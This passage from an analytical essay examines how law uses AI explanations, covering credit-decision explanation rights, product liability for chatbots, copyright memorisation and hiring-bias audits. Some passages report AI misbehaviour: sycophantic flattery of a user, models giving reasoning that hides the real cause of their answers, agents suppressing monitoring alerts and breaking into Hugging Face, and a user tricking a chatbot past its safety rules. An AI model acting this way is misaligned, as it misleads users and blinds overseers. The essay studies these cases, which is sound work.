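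The answer may matter little for credit, because Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, and the GDPR now covers most automated scoring. Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025), in *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion for the Austrian government, conclude that the SCHUFA ruling removed much of the need for a separate right. They think Article 86 still reaches somewhat further, to any use of a system that can substantially influence the outcome. AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024) lists two kinds of decision that the GDPR can miss: those in which a human official takes a real part, and those based on data that do not identify anyone.

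*Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), a manual for businesses from the Research Institute - Digital Human Rights Center, notes that Article 86 gives companies no detailed instructions for complying. In *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC asks the EU to write guidelines that would make explanations useful to people who want to challenge a decision.

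### The American duty to give reasons

American lenders had to give reasons for refusing credit long before neural networks became a concern. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that turns down an applicant must give her the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The Fair Credit Reporting Act separately requires anyone who acts against a person because of a credit report, including employers, landlords and insurers, to notify that person.

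The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, twice explained how the duty applies to AI. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), it told lenders that they must give specific reasons even if the complexity of their models makes those reasons hard to identify. Lenders could use a second, simpler method to approximate those reasons, but had to be able to confirm that the approximation was accurate. In *Circular 2023-03* (2023), the CFPB added that ticking a box on its sample form was not enough unless the box named the real principal reason.

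The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. But the circulars only interpreted the Act and Regulation B, which both still require lenders to give reasons. So does the official commentary on Regulation B, which the trade association CDIA quotes as requiring lenders to disclose the "actual reasons for denial". Lenders must disclose a factor even if the applicant can't see how it relates to her ability to repay.

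### Two true explanations of one refusal

The EU court's suggestion resembles a proposal that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Chris Russell made in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2018). They wanted explanations that would help people understand a decision, contest it or get a different one next time, and they argued that none of this requires an account of the model's workings. A company can instead look for a small change to the person's data that would have changed the result. It searches for altered data *x*′ that make this quantity small:

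λ(*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′)

Here *x* is the applicant's real data, *f* is the model, *y*′ is the score she needed, and *d* measures how far the altered data are from the real data. The search raises λ until the altered application comes close enough to the required score. A computer can run this search by submitting altered applications and reading the scores, so the company doesn't need to examine the model's weights or activations.

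The applicant with 590 points was 10 short of approval. If she had earned €44,000, she would have scored 530 + 110 − 40 = 600. With one late payment instead of two, she would have scored 530 + 100 − 20 = 610. The lender would have approved her in either case. Anyone with access to the model can confirm both explanations in seconds.

The explanation about income gives her something to aim for. But if her bank recorded the second late payment by mistake, this explanation also keeps her from learning that she was denied the loan because of that mistake. A lender that wants to avoid disputes about its records has an incentive to talk about income.

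To find the smallest change, someone still has to decide how to compare €4,000 with a late payment. Wachter and her colleagues suggest dividing each change by how much people typically vary on that item. Suppose applicants typically differ from the median by €12,000 in income and by one late payment. The income change then has a size of 4/12, or about 0.33, and the payment change has a size of 1, so income is the "closest" explanation. If the lender compares her only with people in her own profession, whose incomes typically differ from the median by €3,000, the income change has a size of 1.33 and the late payment becomes the closest explanation. Wachter and her colleagues recommend giving people several different counterfactuals. That would help this applicant, but the EU court did not say how many she should get.

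American law leaves a similar choice. The commentary on Regulation B accepts more than one way of picking the principal reasons from a credit score. A lender may compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people who only just passed, or with the average among all applicants. With invented averages, the two methods can point to different reasons:

| | Points for income | Points for late payments |
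|---|---|---|
| The applicant | 100 | −40 |
| Average of those who just passed | 110 | −40 |
| Average of all applicants | 105 | −10 |

She lost 10 points on income and none on late payments compared with those who barely passed, but 5 on income and 30 on late payments compared with everyone. A lender could mention both factors here, but a real score may use dozens. According to the commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant, so the reasons she sees can depend on the method used.

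### When explanation methods disagree

All of these explanations are faithful, because the formula is simple enough to explain without approximation. With a neural network, the lender may also have to choose between attribution methods that approximate the model in different ways.

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues studied how explanation methods disagree. They interviewed 25 data scientists about what counts as disagreement, then used the answers to build measures such as whether two methods identify the same most important inputs, rank them in the same order, and agree on whether each input raised or lowered the score. They compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on several kinds of data, including credit applications, and found that the methods often disagreed. When they showed such conflicts to people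 who use these tools, many resolved them by rules of thumb, such as trusting a favourite method.

Some disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. LIME estimates how the score changes near one application, while SHAP divides the difference between that application's score and the average score of a comparison group among the inputs. For the formula above, SHAP would give −5 and −30 if the comparison group were all applicants, and −10 and 0 if it were those who just passed. Neither set is wrong, but an applicant who receives only one has no way of knowing that the other exists.

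In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve Their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022), Sebastian Bordt and colleagues argue that post-hoc explanations don't serve the law's aims when the people giving and receiving them have opposing interests. A data scientist debugging her own model wants the truth, so she can compare several methods. A lender explaining a refusal may want to avoid a complaint, and because it chooses the method, the settings and the comparison group, it can keep trying until it finds an explanation it likes. It might even design one to hide bias. An outside examiner can check the explanation only with access to the model, and with that access could test the model directly.

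This is a serious objection to using explanations to hold companies to account, but not a reason to abandon the right. An authority that has the model could check whether a stated counterfactual is true and search for others that the lender left out. Under the EU court's procedure for trade secrets, companies already send protected information to an authority. But authorities may not have the staff to run such tests on ordinary complaints, and the procedure does little for someone who accepts a true but unhelpful explanation and never complains.

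### Rudin's alternative and the new SCHUFA score

Rudin would avoid the problem by not using a black box for such decisions. She points out that an explanation which matched an opaque model in every case would be as complicated as the model, so a simpler one must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model in 90% of cases, the applicant can't tell whether hers is among the other 10%. This objection applies to methods that approximate a model, such as LIME, but not to a counterfactual, which is a claim about one altered application that the lender can check.

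Rudin also disputes the belief that simple models must be less accurate. For data made up of meaningful items, such as debts and payments, she says that different kinds of model often perform about equally well once the data has been carefully prepared. One of her examples is a set of three rules for predicting whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. The rules predict an arrest for anyone with more than three earlier offences, for men aged 18 to 20, and for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences. On data from one Florida county, they were about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use. She notes that companies still have a reason to prefer complicated models, since it is hard to charge for a formula that fits on an index card.

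SCHUFA has made a change of the kind she recommends. According to PwC Legal, its new score uses 12 criteria instead of about 250. People can add up their own points from a published list. The company announced the score in April 2025 and introduced it in March 2026. Between those dates, a court held the announcement against the company. PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* reports that the judges saw no plausible reason for SCHUFA to refuse to explain an old score in detail when it had promised full transparency for future ones.

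A published scorecard greatly weakens Bordt's objection. The lender can still choose which reason to put in a letter, but the applicant can work out every other counterfactual herself.

The German consumer federation vzbv (2026) collected complaints from people whose ratings had fallen under SCHUFA's new system although their finances had not changed. One wrote in March that the drop to merely "good" was neither transparent nor justified. These complaints do not show how common the problem is, since they come only from people upset enough to write. Still, this person could look up the points for each criterion and not see why the criteria should count as they do. A simple model makes the cause of a score easier to find, but SCHUFA would have to defend its choice of criteria in some other way.

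### Whether opacity keeps AI out of mortgage lending

Amodei calls opacity "literally a legal blocker" to using AI for mortgage assessments. He hopes interpretability can give Anthropic a commercial advantage in industries that highly value explanations, so the company would benefit if his legal claim were true.

That claim is too strong as a general statement about the law. None of the rules described above bans opaque models or requires a lender to examine a model's weights and activations. The EU court suggested a kind of explanation that a company can produce by querying its model. In the United States, the lending company Upstart has used machine learning to assess borrowers for years under the same duty to give reasons that applies to mortgages. The law does forbid a lender to refuse someone and then say that its model is too complicated to explain. A lender therefore can't lawfully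 use a model if no method lets it find the real reasons for a refusal, but it can usually find them when the model has a fixed list of inputs.

Amodei's claim is more plausible for large language models. Suppose a bank uses one to read a mortgage applicant's statements, payslips and letters and recommend a decision. The input is thousands of words long, and countless small changes to it might alter the answer. The bank might find that the model would have approved the applicant if she had written "salary" instead of "wages". That counterfactual would be true, but it would be a terrible reason to refuse her a mortgage. The bank can't safely rely on the model's own explanation either. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues showed that language models could change their answers because of an irrelevant feature of the prompt, such as the correct answer always being option A in the examples, and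 then give reasoning that didn't mention it.

Studying the language model's internals could help a bank give an applicant a reason she would understand, whereas a list of influential words might only confuse her. For example, the bank might find a feature for unstable employment and show that removing it changes the recommendation. Before giving that as the reason, the bank would have to show that the feature tracks unstable employment and not, say, foreign-sounding employers. It would be easier to have the language model extract income, debts and late payments from the documents, let a person correct them, and feed them into a scorecard. The applicant could then check both the figures and the calculation.

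## Liability when an AI system causes harm

Someone who ends up in hospital after following a chatbot's medical advice may want the company behind the chatbot to pay for her injury. Courts were deciding similar claims over exploding bottles and faulty brakes long before AI, so the need for a fair way to settle them doesn't depend on concerns about AI catastrophe. The new difficulty is that some of the facts she has to prove may lie inside a trained model.

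The law differs between countries, but four terms recur. Damage is harm that the law compensates, such as an injury. Causation means, roughly, that the damage would not have happened without the conduct or defect the claimant complains about. Fault is a failure to take reasonable care, for example by releasing a medical chatbot without testing it on doses. A product has a defect if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. The manufacturer can be liable for a defect even if the company took reasonable care, which lawyers call strict liability.

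Examining a model's internals could help prove defect and causation. As evidence of a defect, an expert might show that a chatbot confuses weekly with daily doses across a whole class of questions. As evidence of causation, the expert might show that this confusion produced a particular answer. The internals can't prove damage, which is a matter for doctors and accountants. They are also weak evidence of fault, which depends on what people at the company did, knew or should have known, although the company's own studies of the internals may be strong evidence of it.

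### The EU's new directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces a 1985 law on defective products. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. It covers products that reach the market on or after that date. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) added the date itself, which the original text had left out by mistake. A chatbot on sale before that date stays under the old law, but a substantial modification, which can be a software update, makes it a new product.

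The Directive defines software as a product, whether people install it or use it over the internet, and treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. It compensates people, not companies, for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, and loss of data not used for work. It does not cover purely financial loss or discrimination by themselves, so a person refused a loan gets nothing under it. Under the preamble, a manufacturer whose product can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this causes, so a developer cannot avoid liability just by pointing out that nobody can predict what a neural network will do.

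The claimant still has to prove defect, damage and causation, but the Directive makes this easier. Once she has shown that her claim is plausible, a court must order the company to disclose relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal", within limits that protect trade secrets. The company may have to compile new documents from what it holds, and the court can require it to present them in an understandable form. If the company fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

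A further presumption applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure. The claimant then only has to show that a defect, or its causal link to the damage, is likely. One example in the preamble is a causal link that she could prove only by explaining "the inner workings of an AI system". She doesn't have to explain those workings, or even how they make her case hard to prove. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

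The Directive applies only to defective products. Someone who wants to sue a hospital for using an AI system carelessly has to prove fault under national law. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 that would have eased such claims, but withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that the European Parliament split this October over reviving it. Socialists and Greens wanted AI companies to answer for harm as other manufacturers do, while the centre-right thought the AI Act was enough. Another gap is how to divide responsibility among the many companies that may contribute to one AI system, which Jahangir (2026) discusses with Brando Benifei, one of the Socialist members, in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*.

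### Whether the presumptions replace interpretability

Lawmakers have lowered the standard of proof for people harmed by AI systems, so a claimant mostly doesn't need to hire experts to trace the fault through the network. The lower standard costs her nothing and works even if no method can trace the fault.

A company that needs evidence to rebut a presumption has the model's weights, the logs and the staff to study them. Suppose a court presumes that a chatbot's defect caused a user's injury, but the company suspects that the user tricked the chatbot into ignoring its safety rules. The company could use the model's activations to support that account. But it could also rerun the conversation without the trick and see whether the harmful answer disappears, which is cheaper and much easier for a judge to follow.

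A company preparing a defence also has reason to pick the most favourable account, as Bordt and colleagues warned about credit decisions. The duty to disclose helps a little, because a claimant can ask for the unfavourable studies too. A court-appointed expert with access to the model would help more. The presumptions therefore give companies some reason to pay for interpretability research, but mainly for studies of a single past incident that help their defence.

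### What the American states rely on

In the United States, product liability is mostly state law. Ten states sued OpenAI between June and November 2026, and the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) is the closest to an ordinary product case. It includes claims for negligence and for strict liability, both for defective design and for failure to warn. Florida argues that ChatGPT is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, that its dangers outweigh its benefits, and that OpenAI could have designed it more safely.

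Florida's evidence comes from advertisements, conversations with ChatGPT, outside studies, former employees and OpenAI's own publications. None of its allegations depends on interpretability findings such as features, probes or circuits. For example, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, examined ChatGPT's conversations with Allan Brooks, who came to believe that he had made a world-changing mathematical discovery. ChatGPT had agreed with Brooks in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%. Florida also cites OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 as proof that the company knew of the danger, because OpenAI acknowledged there that the model might give advice on committing crimes.

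Internal evidence might strengthen the claim about safer designs, which is one of the vaguer parts of the complaint. Florida says that OpenAI could have left out the product's harmful features and listened to its own scientists. A plaintiff could be more specific by citing Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, who found that subtracting one internal feature suppressed malicious answers in badly trained versions of GPT-4o. She would still have to show that the subtraction works on the version people used and doesn't make the chatbot useless.

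In its complaint, Florida lists Sam Altman's warnings about human extinction among the dangers it says outweigh ChatGPT's benefits. Without those warnings, the complaint would still cite suicides, shootings and bad medical advice.

Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October. Their main allegation is that the company claimed its products were safe when they were harmful (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" (Newsroom America, *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). California sued in November over the agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents of lost control to investigators but disclosed only 27 to the public (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity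 failures*, 2026).

In claims like these, a state has to show that what a company promised differed from what it knew or did. Documents and chat logs can show this without any study of the model. But the states wrote their complaints without access to OpenAI's weights, and their experts may ask for more evidence once the courts order disclosure.

### A wrong dose of methotrexate

Suppose a man in Vienna asks a chatbot how to take methotrexate, a drug that arthritis patients normally take once a week, and mentions two other medicines he takes every morning. The chatbot tells him to take 15 milligrams a day, and after a week he is in hospital with damaged bone marrow. This case is invented, but similar ones exist. Florida's complaint describes a Texas teenager who died after ChatGPT told him he could safely combine kratom, a herbal supplement, with Xanax. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over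 ChatGPT Health Advice* reports a suit by a man who says ChatGPT's advice made him delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism.

The patient in Vienna can prove his damage with hospital records, but whether a product caused it is open to dispute. The Directive's preamble says that information is not a product, and in 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, under the old law, that a bad health tip did not make a newspaper a defective product. The column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. The chatbot's maker could argue that a wrong dose is also just information. The patient could answer that the preamble excludes the content of files such as e-books but names AI systems as software, and that a chatbot produces its advice by running. No court has settled this, and examining the inside of the model will not help to settle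 it.

The patient's expert could try to prove a defect without access to the model's internals by asking the chatbot the same question 1,000 times. If 40 answers recommend a daily dose of methotrexate, a weekly drug in his case, a court could easily find that the chatbot lacks the safety people are entitled to expect. An expert with access to the internals might also find out why the chatbot makes this mistake. Perhaps the features for "every morning" carry over from the other medicines to the methotrexate. She could then predict the same mistake for other weekly drugs and test the prediction. This would matter more to other patients than to him, since 40 dangerous answers are probably enough for his case. His expert does need the right version of the model, so if the company has replaced it, she has to ask for the archived weights just to repeat the question.

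Causation requires that the flaw produced the answer, that the answer made the user take the pills, and that the pills injured him. Doctors can establish the third link. The second depends on his own conduct, and the company will ask whether he read the leaflet in the box. Only the first concerns the model. If the defect is that the chatbot gives wrong doses, that link is easy to prove, because the log shows that it gave one.

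The first link is harder to prove in a negligence claim, where he has to connect his injury to something careless, such as releasing an update without enough testing. Suppose the old version recommended a daily dose in 10 of 1,000 tests and the updated one did so in 40. If the update only added errors, the chance that it was responsible for any one wrong answer is

1 − 10/40 = 75%

which is more likely than not. American courts have used the same reasoning about toxic chemicals, where a doubling of the risk corresponds to 50%. If the old version had made the mistake 30 times, the chance would be only 1 − 30/40 = 25%, and the statistics would favour the company.

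In that second situation, internal evidence could decide the case. An expert could replay the recorded conversation, remove a feature that the update had strengthened, and see whether the chatbot now recommends a weekly dose. If it does, and if removing other features of similar strength makes no difference, she has evidence about the specific answer the patient received, not just about answers in general. But the patient in Vienna doesn't need this evidence if he sues under the Directive, because he doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless.

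### Song lyrics in Munich and photographs in London

In copyright cases, courts have had to consider directly what a model contains. Two courts ruled on this within a week of each other in November 2025 and seemed to reach opposite conclusions.

In GEMA v OpenAI, GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, showed a Munich court that ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics of nine well-known German songs largely word for word in response to simple requests. OpenAI argued that its models store no texts, only parameters that reflect what they have learned from all their training data. The judges compared the answers with the originals and concluded that texts so long and complex could not match by chance. They held that the model contained copies of the lyrics, even if only as numbers expressing probabilities, because people could get the lyrics out again. They also held that the German exception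 for text and data mining did not allow these copies. OpenAI disputed the ruling, which was open to appeal.

In Getty Images v Stability AI, the High Court in London considered whether Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images, was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into Britain. Getty had dropped its copyright claim about the model's outputs. It had also dropped its claim about training, because it could not show that the training took place in Britain. Getty argued that the model was an infringing copy, whether or not it stored any photographs, because making it in Britain would have infringed copyright. The judge held that a model that does not store or reproduce copyright works, and never has, cannot be an infringing copy of them. She later gave Getty permission to appeal on this point.

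The rulings conflict less than they seem to. The Munich judges had outputs that matched the originals, and the London judge was not deciding a claim about outputs. A model can also store copies of some works and not others. Stable Diffusion's weights take up a few gigabytes, or about two bytes for each of the billions of images in its training data, so it can't have stored them all. Yet in 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tested the 350,000 images that occurred most often in that data and got the model to produce near-copies of about a hundred.

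Neither court looked for the works inside the weights. The Munich judges inferred what the model contained from its outputs, and researchers can do the same more precisely. In 2025, A. Feder Cooper and colleagues measured memorisation in open models by giving each model the start of a passage and multiplying the probabilities it assigned to each of the passage's next 50 tokens. They counted a passage as memorised if the product was above one half, which requires an average probability of about 98.6% per token, since 0.986⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5. By this test, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 42% of the first Harry Potter book. The method needs the model's probabilities but not its activations.

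Black-box testing fails when a company filters its chatbot's answers to block song lyrics, because the model may still contain lyrics that nobody outside the company can extract. A songwriter would then need a court order giving her expert access to the unfiltered model. If the court also ordered the company to remove the lyrics, someone would have to check whether retraining had erased them or only made the model less likely to recite them. Studying the model's internals could help with that check, which is probably the best use of such a study in copyright law.

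### The incentive not to look

A company that studies its model closely may find a flaw. It then has to fix the flaw, warn people about it, or risk a jury hearing that it knew and did nothing. A court can also order the company to hand over its report on the study. This gives companies a reason to avoid interpretability research, even if the methods work.

The 2026 suits show that the worry is realistic. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state's complaint cites OpenAI's own disclosure that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts, and a research report in which OpenAI found that more capable models are harder to supervise. A coalition of states led by the Iowa Attorney General has asked OpenAI to preserve all potentially relevant documents and data. *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*,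 by the newsletter writer theinnovationattorney, reports that a subpoena from 42 attorneys general asks for material on sycophancy and for model specifications.

Ignorance can also help a defendant. In a case about the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A company that ran a probe for violent intentions on every conversation would find it harder to argue that it could not have known.

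A company's incentive to audit its model depends on the liability rule. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the model has a flaw that would cause €20 million of damage. An internal audit that always finds the flaw costs €0.5 million and a repair costs €1 million, so auditing costs 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = €0.6 million on average, including any repair. If the company is liable only for flaws it knew about, skipping the audit costs it nothing. If it is liable for every flaw, skipping the audit costs 0.1 × 20 = €2 million on average, so auditing saves it €1.4 million.

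The EU has moved close to the second rule. Under its Directive, a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect using the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time. A company's own ignorance therefore does not help its defence. If a university publishes a method that finds dosing errors, the defence becomes weaker for every maker of medical chatbots, including those that never read the paper. Negligence under American law also depends on what a company should have known, and Florida uses that phrase throughout its complaint.

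The reply is weaker if audits are unreliable. If an audit finds the flaw only one time in five, the average cost of auditing in the example rises to 0.5 + 0.1 × (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 20) = €2.12 million, slightly more than the cost of not auditing. The audit has to find the flaw about 26% of the time to pay for itself. Strict liability rewards methods that work, and a company that doubts interpretability can spend the money on more black-box tests.

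The EU's disclosure rule still leaves companies some incentive not to study their models, because it covers only evidence they have. A company that never studied its model has no study to disclose, although a claimant could ask for the model itself. In the US, a federal rule of evidence generally prevents a plaintiff from using a safety improvement made after an accident to prove that the product was defective. But many courts don't extend this protection to the investigation that led to the improvement. Companies can have lawyers direct an investigation so that its results stay confidential, which protects the company but also prevents others from learning what it found.

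Nobody seems to have measured how much research these fears prevent. OpenAI and Anthropic both published damaging accounts of their own models in 2026 while facing actual or possible lawsuits, so the incentive to stay quiet has not stopped all disclosure. But if California's figures are right, OpenAI kept most of its incidents from the public.

### Interpretability findings as expert evidence

No court seems to have published a judgment admitting a circuit, a probe or a sparse autoencoder's features as expert evidence of why a model did something. But courts have accepted evidence about the internal workings of ordinary software. In Bookout v. Toyota, a 2013 Oklahoma case about a car that accelerated out of control, the software engineer Michael Barr studied Toyota's source code under tight security and testified that a failure in one software task could leave the throttle open and disable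 some of the safeguards. The jury found Toyota liable, even though NASA engineers had earlier found no electronic cause for such accidents and Barr could not prove that the failure had happened in this car.

Unlike source code, which engineers write for other engineers to read, a neural network has to be interpreted, so an expert witness would have to defend her method as well as her conclusion. American federal courts require expert testimony to come from reliable methods, and judges commonly ask whether a method is testable, what its error rate is and whether other specialists accept it. Testimony based on circuits would be open to challenge because, as Méloux and colleagues found, several circuits can fit the same network. Testimony based on features from a sparse autoencoder would be too, because the features depend on the autoencoder's training text. A probe is more likely to meet the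 standard, because an expert can test it on thousands of labelled conversations not used to train it and tell the court how often it was wrong.

In Europe, the first such evidence may come from an expert who works for neither side, like the one the Viennese court appointed in the Dun & Bradstreet case.

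## Testing models for discrimination

A woman who thinks a hiring program rejected her because of her sex can rarely prove it from her own case, since the program may have rejected thousands of men too. She needs a comparison, either between groups of applicants or between two applications that differ only in the applicant's sex. Both kinds of comparison have been used for decades and neither requires looking inside a model, so they are strong alternatives to examining its internals.

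The law distinguishes unequal treatment from unequal impact. An employer treats people unequally if a protected trait such as race or sex, or a stand-in for it, affects the decision. A hiring method has an unequal impact if its outcomes differ between groups, whatever the reason.

### What selection rates can show

In 1978, American federal agencies adopted the four-fifths rule. If one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's rate, the agencies generally regard the difference as evidence of unequal impact. Suppose a program passes 300 of 1,000 men and 200 of 1,000 women. The rates are 30% and 20%, and the ratio is 20/30 = 0.67, which is below 0.8. An auditor can calculate this without knowing how the program works. She needs enough applicants, though, because 3 out of 10 and 2 out of 10 give the same ratio but could easily differ by chance.

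These figures can't tell her whether the program treats women differently. Suppose it passes 40% of applicants who have a forklift licence and 10% of those who don't, regardless of sex. If two thirds of the men and one third of the women have a licence, the rates are

men: 2/3 × 40% + 1/3 × 10% = 30%

women: 1/3 × 40% + 2/3 × 10% = 20%

The licence accounts for the whole gap. Under American law, the employer would have to show that the job requires the licence, and could still lose if another method worked as well and had a less unequal impact.

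A program can also treat men and women unequally and still pass them at equal rates. If the women had more licences than the men, a program that ignored sex would pass 30% of women and 20% of men. A program that marked women down until only 20% passed would have a perfect ratio of 1.

Unequal treatment is therefore a question about causes, namely whether the program would have decided differently if the applicant had been a man and nothing else had changed. Auditors investigate this with paired applications. In an experiment published in 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements with invented résumés and found that résumés with typically White names received 50% more callbacks than those with typically Black names. An auditor can run thousands of pairs through a language model in a day, and *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking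 Systems* (2026) proposes having AI agents write the applications.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, was the world's first law requiring companies to commission and publish bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (2024). Mayuga (2025), whose department enforces the law, told the city council that employers may not use an automated hiring tool unless it has been audited within the past year. The auditor calculates selection rates by race and sex and divides each by the highest rate, as under the four-fifths rule, but the law sets no passing mark. The required audit doesn't cover age or disability, or test for unequal treatment.

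Few employers seem to comply with New York City's Local Law 144. *Null Compliance* checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits. It could not determine how many of the others were breaking the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective". City officials had found one problem among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations in the same group (*NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*). Better interpretability methods would not fix these problems with compliance and enforcement.

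### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued the software company Workday in 2023 (WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He says its screening software kept him out of more than 100 jobs before any employer considered him (Hale's *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*, 2026). Workday denies discriminating. In 2024 the judge let Mobley's claim of unequal impact go ahead but dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination. In June 2026 she again refused to dismiss the case (Sellers's *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, 2026). Workday also argued that California's civil rights laws don't apply, which she called "odd" (Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*). President Trump told federal agencies in 2025 to give low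 priority to unequal-impact cases, but private plaintiffs like Mobley can still bring them.

The most important evidence will probably be selection rates, which Workday and its customers have and Mobley doesn't. The model's internals could matter later in such a case. If the rates differ between groups and the employers can justify their criteria, the plaintiffs can still win by pointing to an alternative that works as well with less unequal impact, which might be a modified version of the same model.

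### Karvonen and Marks on résumé screening

Adam Karvonen, an independent researcher, and Samuel Marks of Anthropic built modified models of this kind. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025), they paired real IT résumés with names and pronouns that suggested a Black or White man or woman, and asked language models whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate.

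With a bare prompt, the models chose Black and White candidates for interviews at nearly the same rate. The researchers then added details that an employer might include, such as the company's name, the location and a description of its culture from Meta's careers page. In Mistral Small 24B, the gap between the two groups rose from 2 to 11 percentage points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. The gaps always favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. They persisted after the researchers deleted everything about diversity from Meta's text. They disappeared when the models had to reason before answering, but came back when the prompt also asked for only the top 10% of candidates.

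The written reasoning gave no sign of the bias. Keyword searches and a review by GPT-4o found no case in which a model cited race or gender. Karvonen and Marks also looked at 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's identity, and again found none. In one pair of identical résumés, the model accepted "Tamika Williams", citing her transferable skills from government work, but rejected "Todd Baker", citing among other reasons that his experience was mainly in government.

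To reduce the bias, the researchers edited the activations of four openly available models. They ran each model on a separate set of invented scenarios and averaged its activations for each racial group. The difference between the averages, after some rescaling, gave a direction *u*. They measured how far each group's average extended along *u* and took the midpoint, *b*. Then, while the model read a résumé, they replaced its activations *v* with

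*v* − (*v* · *u* − *b*)*u*

Suppose the two groups average 3 and 1 along this direction, so that *b* is 2. An applicant who measures 2.6 has 0.6 subtracted, and one who measures 1.2 has 0.8 added. Every applicant ends up at 2, so the model can no longer use this direction to tell them apart. The researchers did the same for gender, in every layer and at every token.

The edit reduced the gaps to under 1 point in most settings and under 2.5 in all of them. It also shrank the gap when the only clue to race was a college. The models had favoured members of alumni groups from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, over those from Georgetown and Emory. These colleges differ in prestige as well as in their students' race, so paired applications alone can't show why the models did this. Because the edit targeted race, the models were probably inferring race from the college.

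The table shows how much the edit lowered the models' scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, and how it changed the share of candidates they would interview in the realistic setting.

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Interview rate before | Interview rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
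| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in interview rates mainly to the removal of bias. That can't be the whole explanation for Gemma-3 12B. If a model closes a 12-point gap between two groups of equal size by raising the lower rate, its overall rate rises by only 6 points, but this model's rose by 13.5. The edit seems to have made the model more lenient towards everyone. An employer would have to notice and correct this.

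The researchers found the bias with paired résumés and needed the model's internals only to correct it. They also tried to use a model's features in the simple setting to predict how biased it would become in the realistic one. They saw a suggestive correlation, but they had few models and many ways of doing the analysis. When they tried to predict which anti-bias instructions would fail, the results were inconsistent.

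### Later tests

Other teams have found mostly smaller gaps in the same direction. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran 24,024 pairs of applications through each of 14 models. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured White names by 2.12 points. Each of the newer models either had no significant gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points.

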